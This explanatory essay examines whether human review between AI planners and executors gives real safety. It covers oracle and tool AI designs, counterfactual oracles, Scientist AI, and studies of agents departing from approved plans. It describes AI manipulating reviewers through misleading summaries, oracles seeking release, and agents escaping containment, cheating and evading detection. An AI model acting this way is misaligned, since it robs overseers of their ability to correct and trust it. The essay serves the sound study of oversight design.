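# Separating planning from execution in autonomous systems, and whether human review is a real safety gate

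## Planner, reviewer and executor: how the separation works

When planning is separated from execution, one system proposes what to do, somebody approves the proposal, and another actor carries it out. For example, a navigation system offers a driver a route, software computes a radiotherapy plan that needs a physician's signature, or a coding assistant lists the changes it would make and waits for the programmer. Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence and many rules for robots also rely on this arrangement. Its appeal is that it uses the machine's skill while leaving the decision to a person. It is less clear how much safety the person adds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

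Suppose a disk-cleaning program scans a laptop, lists 200 files that look like duplicates, and shows a prompt asking the owner to approve deleting them. The program is the *planner*, the system that works out what should be done and proposes it. The list is the *plan*, which in other settings may be a route, a series of steps, a piece of code or a treatment. The owner is the *reviewer*, who judges the plan before anything happens. The prompt is the *gate*, a point that the plan cannot pass without approval. The routine that deletes the files is the *executor*. People and machines can fill these roles in other combinations. For example, software may propose a drug, a doctor may approve it, and a nurse may give it, which makes the nurse the executor. A reviewer can also be a program.

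Even at this scale, the designer has to decide where to put the gate. GNU's *rm*, a standard command for deleting files on Linux, has two options for this. With -i, it prompts before every removal and skips the file unless the user answers yes. With -I, it prompts once if the command covers more than three files or a whole directory tree, and cancels the entire command unless the user answers yes. The manual calls the second option "less intrusive than -i, while still giving protection against most mistakes". To delete two hundred files, the user therefore makes either two hundred decisions or one. The person who typed the command also answers the prompt, so the planner and reviewer are the same person, and the gate is more likely to catch a typing mistake than a bad idea.

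The same choice arises with agents, AI systems that take actions themselves in pursuit of a goal. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a "permission mode" determines which actions need the user's approval. By default, no mode approves dangerous deletions automatically, though the user can turn off the approval prompt for them in the most permissive mode. A classifier can also act as the reviewer instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, one now checks actions by default for most subscribers.

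### Approving first, or vetoing in time

Human-factors engineers, who study how people and machines share work, had terms for this long before coding agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) discusses how much of the work of operating a remotely controlled underwater vehicle a computer should take over, and sets out a ten-level scale of automation. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. Over levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person is told afterwards.

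If the reviewer doesn't respond because they are asleep or busy, a level 5 system does nothing while a level 6 system proceeds, so only level 5 has a gate in the sense defined above.

A single scale of automation also combines how much the computer decides with how much it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated the two by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The planner handles the first three stages and the executor handles the fourth, with the review gate between them.

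By the time the owner of the laptop sees the list, the program has already settled which folders to scan and what counts as a duplicate. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, says that in recommendation software in general, a suggestion often rests on a series of earlier decisions by the system, and the person who accepts the suggestion also accepts those decisions.

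Splitting the stages also affects how well people recover when automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task under different divisions of labour. Automating execution helped most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, the people it had removed from that stage recovered worse. This is one small simulation, and Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed that models of levels and stages may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The models are probably safer to use for describing systems than for predicting what operators will do.

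### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose that a share *p* of all plans is harmful and that the reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful ones, the *detection rate*. The share of all plans that are harmful and still get through is then

p × (1 − d).

Halving *p* helps exactly as much as halving the reviewer's misses, but adding a reviewer can raise *p*. The EDPS paper warns that an organisation that counts on human checks may put less work into testing the system itself. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, the tools or the understanding to do so. A gate that stops half of all harmful plans adds no safety if its presence leads the makers to release a planner that produces twice as many.

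The detection rate means little alone, because a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how well people check AI work "rewards suspicion" if it counts only the errors they catch. Judging a reviewer also requires the *false rejection rate*, the share of acceptable plans that the reviewer stops.

In a hypothetical case, one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer rejects 90% of harmful plans and 5% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 plans, 100 are harmful, and the reviewer stops 90 of them and lets 10 through. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable plans. That is about 55 acceptable plans rejected for each harmful one caught, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 rejections are correct.

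This reviewer's needless refusals come from the rarity of harm, not from a fault in the reviewer. Alarm designers know this problem well. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn drivers of collisions that are not coming, because collisions are rare. Drivers dislike these false warnings. At a gate, needless refusals annoy whoever is waiting for the plan, and after fifty of them a manager has some reason to blame the reviewer.

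A reviewer who is told to object less will also miss more errors. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise, can be used to calculate how many more. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in AI output. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell bad output from good, from response bias, which is how readily they object given the same evidence. In the simplest version, sensitivity equals z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the reviewer above, that gives 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. The table keeps sensitivity at that value and changes only how readily the reviewer objects.

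| Readiness to object | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Good plans rejected per harmful one caught | Share of rejections that are right | Harmful plans passed, per 100,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 99% | 27% | 277 | 0.4% | 1 |
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 55 | 1.8% | 10 |
| Low | 73% | 1% | 14 | 7% | 27 |
| Very low | 31% | 0.03% | 1 | 50% | 69 |

This reviewer would have to let 69 of the 100 harmful plans through to be right in half of its refusals. Only higher sensitivity would let it catch more harmful plans and also be right in a larger share of its refusals.

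Whether 55 needless refusals per catch is too many depends on the stakes. The best threshold for objecting depends on the odds against harm and how bad each kind of mistake is. With the numbers above, the 5% setting is best if letting a harmful plan through is about 590 times as bad as a needless refusal. That many refusals would be absurd for duplicate holiday photos, but they seem a small burden for a surgical plan, where each one takes ten minutes of somebody's time.

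The formula also quantifies the difference between approving plans first (level 5) and vetoing them in time (level 6). If the reviewer reads only 70% of plans before the veto window closes, the effective detection rate at level 6 drops from 90% to 63%, and 37 of the 100 harmful plans pass instead of 10. At level 5 the unread plans wait for review. That delay is a real drawback, and avoiding it is the argument for level 6.

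Longer plans are more likely to contain a flaw. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, a plan of *n* steps contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for ten steps, 9.5% for a hundred and 39% for five hundred. These figures are only illustrative, because real flaws cluster and many do no harm. If every flaw did matter, a reviewer with the same two rates as in the earlier example would be right in 92% of refusals of 500-step plans, but would pass a flawed plan about once in every 25 submissions, up from once in 10,000.

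Keeping a 90% detection rate over 500 steps would also be hard for a reviewer. Checking the plan step by step may not solve the problem, because a 5% false alarm rate on each step produces an average of 25 objections to a plan with nothing wrong in it.

### Five conditions for a real gate

The two rates used so far to describe the reviewer depend on the reviewer's situation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if they can make a difference to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), are in command of their own actions (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). The definition omits competence because the paper treats it as a means to these four conditions.

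Their account covers oversight of any kind, including a hand on the stop button. For a gate between a planner and an executor, it is more practical to ask five narrower questions, and a gate that fails on any of them is open to doubt:

1. Does the reviewer have the information needed to tell a harmful plan from an acceptable one?
2. Does the reviewer have the competence to use that information?
3. Does the reviewer have enough time for a plan of this length and difficulty?
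4. Can the reviewer refuse, in practice as well as on paper?
5. Can the executor do only what the reviewer approved?

Information and competence are separate questions because a warning sign can be on the screen without helping the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three conditions: the cue must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Time belongs on the list because it limits all of this. On refusal, Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace routinely ignores.

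One Polish system failed on all of the first four questions. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. The system formally had human review, since advisors at the job centres had the authority to override it. But according to the EDPS paper, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

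Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019 and issued debt notices, is harder to fit to the five questions. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and could in theory have overridden them, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Sterz and colleagues would class this as a failure of intentions, which the questions do not mention. The question about the power to refuse partly covers it, since a target can discourage refusal without forbidding it. But a reviewer who meets all five conditions and doesn't care can still approve everything. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and someone still has to measure the detection rate.

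A supervisor can stop a running machine, but a reviewer of plans acts only through the plan, so approval means little if the executor is free to do something else. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent writes out what it intends to do before it changes any files. According to Anthropic's documentation, approving the plan ends plan mode, moves the session to a permission mode the user picks when approving, and starts the agent editing. The options include reviewing each edit by hand and starting the agent in auto mode. From then on, the permission mode, not the text of the plan, determines which actions need further approval. By contrast, if the disk cleaner's executor receives the list of 200 names and can touch nothing else, the owner's approval covers only those 200 deletions, provided that the files behind the names have not changed since the owner looked.

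## Oracle and tool AI: systems that advise but do not act

A bad plan does less damage if nothing happens until a person acts on it. In several proposals for very capable AI, the system therefore only answers questions or suggests plans, and people choose which plans to carry out. The person who reviews a plan is then usually the one who carries it out. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how much safer this would make AI, partly because an answer can affect the world by influencing the people who read it.

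### Oracles, tools, predicted approval and services

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) describe an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, which leaves any further action to people. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, even though it seems to have few ways to do harm without a robot arm, bank account or network connection. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, they looked at physically confining the machine, the risk that it would manipulate the people around it, and which questions are safe to ask.

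Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this picture of a dangerous mind in a box left out a simpler option. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on AI risk, he gave the example of Google Maps, which uses map data to score possible routes to a destination and displays the best one. The driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would happen along the way, and which other actions also score well.

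Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all software. He also saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, since it isn't instructed to bring about a high P. To the objection that a tool might do something dangerous to get the data it needs, he replied that it could propose the data collection and explain why. People could stop reviewing such proposals once experience had shown that this step worked, so even the original case for tools allowed for removing some gates.

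In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a system that acts on a prediction of the human reviewer's verdict instead of waiting for the review. For each action available to it, his *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly a human overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano thought this was safer than giving a machine a goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off. If the overseer would rate resistance badly, an approval-directed agent scores it badly too. The design saves the overseer a lot of time, but it repeats the overseer's mistakes, and training on people's approval can also reward plans for being persuasive.

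Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a model in which broad capability comes from many separate systems rather than a single one. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. People or other services decide what to do with the result. Some services do act, for example by driving a vehicle, but only within their own task. Drexler thought this was safer because people could get the benefits without building a system with open-ended goals, and because one service could check another's work. He did not dismiss the risks from agents, and wrote in a later passage, quoted in the LessWrong post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

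### Danger in the planning itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that much of the danger already lies in the program that searches for a plan and explains it, so leaving out the execution step reduces the danger less than Karnofsky hoped.

Yudkowsky noted that even Google Maps does not compare every possible route. On harder problems, a planner can examine only a tiny share of the possible plans, so its choice depends on how it searches as well as on the objective people gave it. It may also have to invent new methods. Computer scientists took about thirty years to write a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and a planner that outdoes people at such problems would have to be capable of similar research. Yudkowsky therefore expected a powerful tool to work internally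 much like an agent. Both need to model the world, find the user in that model, and work out what the user wants.

The essayist Gwern Branwen took the point about search further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a capable tool contains its own search processes, and that while working out how to plan, one of these might find a dangerous subgoal and start to carry it out. Any harm would then come before the reviewer had anything to read. This could happen only if the planning program had some way of acting, so it matters what the planner can access while it is still working.

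Yudkowsky also doubted that the summary would be as simple as a map display. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search tree with billions of move sequences. Designers might therefore favour plans with explanations that people understand and that turn out to be accurate. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is near and certain. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

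One participant in another LessWrong thread, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, objected that a machine like this still works like an agent. A tool would choose the answer in one step and the presentation in another, so it would not select a presentation for its effect on the reader. This deals with the disease example, because the machine would have no reason to frighten the patient. But the presentation step still needs a standard for judging summaries.

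Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 oracle paper, thought this standard was nearly the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he wrote that the most efficient plan for ending human suffering might be to kill everyone, but that the plan would appear as a list of steps such as funding a laboratory, running an algorithm and emailing a politician. The reviewer would depend on the machine's summary to know where those steps led. If the designers defined a good summary as one that people in the future would agree was good, a summary would meet the definition if the plan ended with the machine rewiring people's minds until they agreed.

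A reviewer who can understand only a plan's summary may catch 90% of harmful plans on average but almost none of those with misleading summaries. Some readers objected that Armstrong was assuming an opaque machine, when many planning programs store their knowledge in a form that people can read. That was a fair description of much of the software of 2012, but not of today's large neural networks.

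Armstrong also worried that a tool would come to favour plans that people never want to stop. If a plan begins with obvious murders, people will abandon it after the first one or two, so it scores badly at reaching the goal. Plans score well if people keep following them, whether because they are good or because they are seductive. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he added that the user's most effective resource is often the AI itself, so the best-scoring plans will tend to put the AI to work, and a reviewer who approves one turns the tool into an agent.

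Both arguments depend on how the machine scores plans. If the score includes how people will react to the proposal, the machine can raise the score by manipulating them. Leaving their reaction out removes that incentive but makes the machine worse at judging plans that only work if people cooperate. That drawback is minor when planning a route but serious when planning a public health campaign.

### A forecast that makes itself true

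A forecast can do harm too, even if it is accurate and recommends nothing. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate the self-fulfilling prophecy, and the same example works for an oracle. Suppose a widely trusted oracle publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank this month. If it publishes 2%, depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 2%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot repay everyone at once, and the chance really is 99%. Either forecast is accurate once it is public, so a reviewer who checks only for accuracy would approve either one.

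Rewarding the oracle for accuracy can make this worse. If forecasts are scored by squared error, with a run counted as 1 and no run as 0, a correct forecast of probability *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0196 for the 2% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. The forecast that ruins the bank gets the better score because it makes the outcome more certain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an AI trained to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable.

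A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. Google Maps changes traffic because so many drivers follow it, as Gwern points out, and a quiet street may stop being quiet once the app recommends it. Sometimes people want this effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that identifies future risks, where the best outcome is that people read the warning and prevent the harm.

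### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for a way to reward an oracle for accuracy without rewarding it for influence. They assumed, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Releasing itself would earn the oracle the highest reward, so under ordinary scoring it would give that answer.

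Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows. After the oracle has produced its answer, an event E happens with some small probability. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is shut down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is therefore

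R = 1_E × S(answer, outcome),

where 1_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true expectation. The negative of the squared error is one such rule.

The expected reward for an answer is the probability of E times the expected score given E. People read the answer only if E does not happen, and the reward is then zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. When E does happen, nobody reads the answer, so it cannot affect the outcome. The oracle can therefore raise its reward only by predicting more accurately what happens when its answer stays secret. In the bank example, the chance of a run in that case is 2% whatever the oracle says. A forecast of 2% has an expected squared error of 0.0196, compared with about 0.96 for a forecast of 99%.

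The argument depends on the oracle being unable to tamper with the scoring system or affect whether E happens. It also depends on the oracle maximising only this reward, which training may not achieve.

The design has several drawbacks. The most basic is that its answers describe a world slightly different from the one people live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned between 0 and 25 if no forecast was published, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if one was. The network learned to predict profits without a published forecast almost perfectly, but its error when forecasts were published never went to zero. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast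 of 10.5 would have come true, and an oracle scored on published forecasts would have learned to give it.

The error matters less when readers want to know what will happen if they do nothing. If a counterfactual oracle forecasts an 80% chance of a flood, that is the chance if nobody acts on the forecast. A town needs that figure to decide whether to raise its dikes.

Feedback is also scarce. If E happens once in a hundred questions, the oracle learns from one answer in a hundred, and people have to go without that answer. They can't put the question to a second oracle, because the first could predict that people will read the second one's answer, and its forecast would no longer describe a world without any oracle's influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the machine uses for planning. People then don't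 have to discard real answers, but the design's safety depends more heavily on that model.

Another limit of the counterfactual oracle is that it suits forecasts much better than plans. The automatic system can score only questions whose outcomes can be checked even when nobody reads the answer. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, Armstrong and O'Rourke note, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is erased. If they ask which treatment to use, an automatic system would have to carry out an unread recommendation to score it, which would be execution without any review.

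### Choosing from a short list

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the answers the machine can give. It picks from a list that people have drawn up and believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm, and allow only shorter messages.

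In effect, the review takes place before the planner runs. A person can read a list of 32 answers with care and remove any that look dangerous, which nobody can do for every possible essay. The design also suits plans better than the counterfactual oracle does, because people can act on the answer first and reward the oracle later. If the list contains the stocks on an exchange, for instance, the oracle could earn

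(number of stocks − rank of the chosen stock) / (number of stocks − 1),

which is 1 for the stock that does best that week and 0 for the one that does worst. Softer questions are possible as well. To find out which research project deserves money, a funder could back the oracle's choice along with one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent the bank run, though. "Will there be a run on this bank?" can be answered with one bit, and a trusted "yes" could start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Somebody has to judge in advance which questions meet that condition, and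 it is far from obvious whether requests for stock tips do.

Short answers can also combine into a long one. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, a designer might get five bits (32 possible answers) from each of two oracles. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, this is safe if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can only check both halves together, each oracle can contribute half of a harmful message and share in the reward for release. Approving 32 individual answers does not establish that all 1,024 pairs are safe. For the same reason, the reward must depend only on the current answer. An oracle rewarded over a long series of questions could give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

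### Scientist AI

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle designs assume a machine that would manipulate people if that served its goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to train a machine that never acquires such goals. In their 2025 paper, they divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals, and argue that dangerous agency requires all three. Their *Scientist AI* is meant to have a great deal of intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals.

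The proposed Scientist AI has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. A query consists of a context X and a statement Y, and the output is the probability that Y is true given X. The system keeps no memory between queries. Any consistent query has a single correct probability, given the data and the initial assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the effect it would have. Real training only approximates this. People or separate programs take any actions.

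Human text is full of goals, lies and flattery, and a model that imitates it may pick these up. The design therefore treats each document as evidence that somebody made a claim, and the truth of the claim as a separate unknown. If a company writes on its web page that a drug is safe, the system should learn that the company wrote this, and then estimate how likely the drug is to be safe.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), presents LawZero's main result so far on the safety of the design, a formal argument. Its central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training must never reward or select a predictor because of what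 its published answers caused. Developers must not choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release, since that would favour a version that steers events towards its own forecasts. The predictor learns from a fixed data set, and later outcomes can enter only as ordinary data for a future training run.

The 2026 paper also addresses the bank run. The predictor treats publication as an action whose effects it can estimate, so it can report that publishing a forecast of 2% leads to a 2% chance of a run and publishing 99% leads to a 99% chance. Separate code must still choose between these two consistent forecasts, but it does so using written criteria that people can audit, which could include a preference for the less harmful forecast.

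The same code acts as a gate. Before it releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the increase exceeds a threshold, the code withholds the answer. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the code withholds the answer and 0.2% if it releases it. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer and a threshold of 1 allows it. An increase from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by almost the same amount but adds ten times as much expected harm, so the right threshold depends on how likely the harm was to begin with.

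Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor by accident is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and C to be modest because nothing in training favours those answers. These expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, and the bound is only as reliable as the values used for C and R.

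The proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The step that turns raw text into claims and facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview of the design and a set of experiments on whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal activity, but none of this work tests a full Scientist AI.

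One planned use of the Scientist AI is to review the actions of other AI systems and block those that are too likely to do harm. Bengio and colleagues say that such a reviewer must be at least as capable as the system it reviews, or that system could get around it. In this arrangement, the system under review does both the planning and the execution.

### The pressure to let tools act

Even a perfectly safe adviser does not help much if people prefer systems that act. Gwern argues that they will, first because systems that act are faster. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast planner can only double the number of decisions. The faster the planner gets, the more a company gains by dropping the reviewer. The second reason is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to collect, run experiments and decide how long to think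 about a problem. It can also behave like a tool whenever acting would not help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Yudkowsky had already questioned Karnofsky's claim that software naturally works by making suggestions. He pointed out that a computer does not ask permission before reallocating memory, nor does a car before applying stability control. People overlook the many programs that act without consulting them.

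AI companies' deployments in 2026 fit the argument about speed fairly well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from 2025 in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents or a coming age of agents. For most subscribers, a classifier rather than the user now reviews Claude Code's actions by default. The risks have followed, and Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had set, such as launching cyberattacks.

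But tool AI has not disappeared. Drivers still choose their own routes, and physicians still sign radiotherapy plans. Gwern expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change in some fields. Even Claude Code still prompts the user before dangerous deletions by default. People seem to drop human review first where it is slow compared with the work and most mistakes are easy to undo, which is true of a lot of programming.

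The evidence on capability is less clear. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how today's most powerful systems learn first by imitating huge amounts of human text, then from rewards for answers that users approve of. Much of their ability thus comes from prediction on fixed data, which is how a tool AI might learn. This counts against the idea that a system must act in the world to become capable, but it doesn't show that a pure predictor could match an agent.

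Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) uses the argument from competition to support oracles. Byrnes argued that somebody will always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe alternative to any safe design, so societies will eventually have to agree on a limit. He thought "Output pixels onto a screen and nothing else" would be a simpler limit to specify and check than a rule about how much impact an agent may have. He also hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would take real technical work. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

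His hope about the technical barrier looks weak now. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent with a simple loop of asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding the result into the next question. LawZero is also working on agentic extensions of its design. The rule about pixels has a similar gap, because even if an inspector confirms that a machine only writes to a screen, its user may be copying every line into a terminal without reading it.

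## Whether the executor does what was approved

A review gate protects people only if the executor sticks to the approved plan, and nothing forces most AI agents to do so. Such an agent works in a loop where a language model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action. The plan is part of the model's input each time, but the model can depart from it. The alternative is to make the plan the *control flow*, so that an ordinary program goes through the steps in order and calls the model only for the work inside each one. The model may still do a step badly, but it cannot skip or add one. The reviewer may see the same numbered list under either design, so the list may not show whether the executor has to follow it.

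### How often agents keep to their plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow a plan that is only advisory. The study tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs). In each run, the model wrote a plan, then worked through the task in an ordinary loop with the plan in view. No human approved the plans, but the experiment shows how much approval would have been worth.

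A program then compared each plan with the record of the agent's actions. It ignored any text in the plan that described no action and tried to match each remaining step to something the agent did. It counted the plan as followed only if all the steps matched in their planned order, but it allowed extra actions in between.

By this rule, the share of runs that kept to the plan ranged from 12.1% (Gemma on SWE-bench) to 67.9% (DeepSeek on WebArena), and it fell steeply as plans got longer. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the three models. Some figures for long plans come from only a few runs.

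| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Part of this fall follows from the rule that a single missed step fails the whole run. If Qwen had a 77% chance of following each step on Mind2Web, it would fully follow about 31% of plans with four or five steps, 18% of those with six or seven, and 10% of those with eight to ten. The measured shares were 31.5%, 17.9% and 8.6%. These results fit an agent that is about equally likely to depart from the plan at any step, and so has more chances to do so in a longer plan. On ALFWorld, the shares for two of the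 three models fell faster than a constant chance per step would predict.

The rule is also imprecise. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, they agreed on only 71 (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rule's results matched each person's judgments about as well as the two people's judgments matched each other. The rule is lenient in a way that matters for safety, because an agent passes if it carries out every planned step, however many unplanned steps it adds. It is also too strict in some cases, because many of the plans explicitly let the agent revise later steps. But even when DeepSeek and Qwen had declared a fixed plan, they kept to it in only 26% to 30% of runs on Mind2Web and SWE-bench.

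None of the three models was among the strongest available in September 2026, so the leading agents may do better. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found similar departures in 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four other models, also not the strongest of their time. The agent was instructed to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. Some departures were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs, and two of the models ran the project's existing tests although the plan didn't mention them. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate. On a harder set of bugs, compliance dropped by 13% on average, so the plan was a worse guide to what the agent would do.

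Plans do affect what agents do. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information to look up first. In one group of retail tasks, the agent chose one item in 91% of runs when the plan put it first, and in 0.3% when the plan put the other first. Across all groups, switching the priority changed how often the agent chose an item by 60 to 99 percentage points. The study measured only one early decision, so its findings are compatible with the results for whole runs. An agent can follow its plan at almost any given step and still depart from it somewhere in ten steps.

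### What enforcement changes

Oota and colleagues also ran the tasks with executors that enforce the structure of a plan. In the most striking result, DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% with the plan as advice to 92% with an executor called Search. Search writes about three competing plans, tries each one in a freshly reset simulation, and keeps the attempt that an AI judge rates highest. Extra attempts alone do not explain the gain, since three ordinary runs with the same judge reached only 53%. However, Search can't be used directly on a customer's database, which can't be reset after a failed attempt.

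The executor closest to an approval gate is Predefined, which sets the whole plan in advance and never changes it. Its results are much weaker. On ALFWorld, it raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 56% and Qwen's from 54% to 55%, though Gemma's rose from 15% to 52%. On WebArena, DeepSeek did worse with the fixed plan (37%) than with the plan as advice (47%). The executor also often didn't finish the plan within its limit on the number of actions. It completed the full plan in 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, but in only 1% of the bug fixes that DeepSeek and Qwen attempted.

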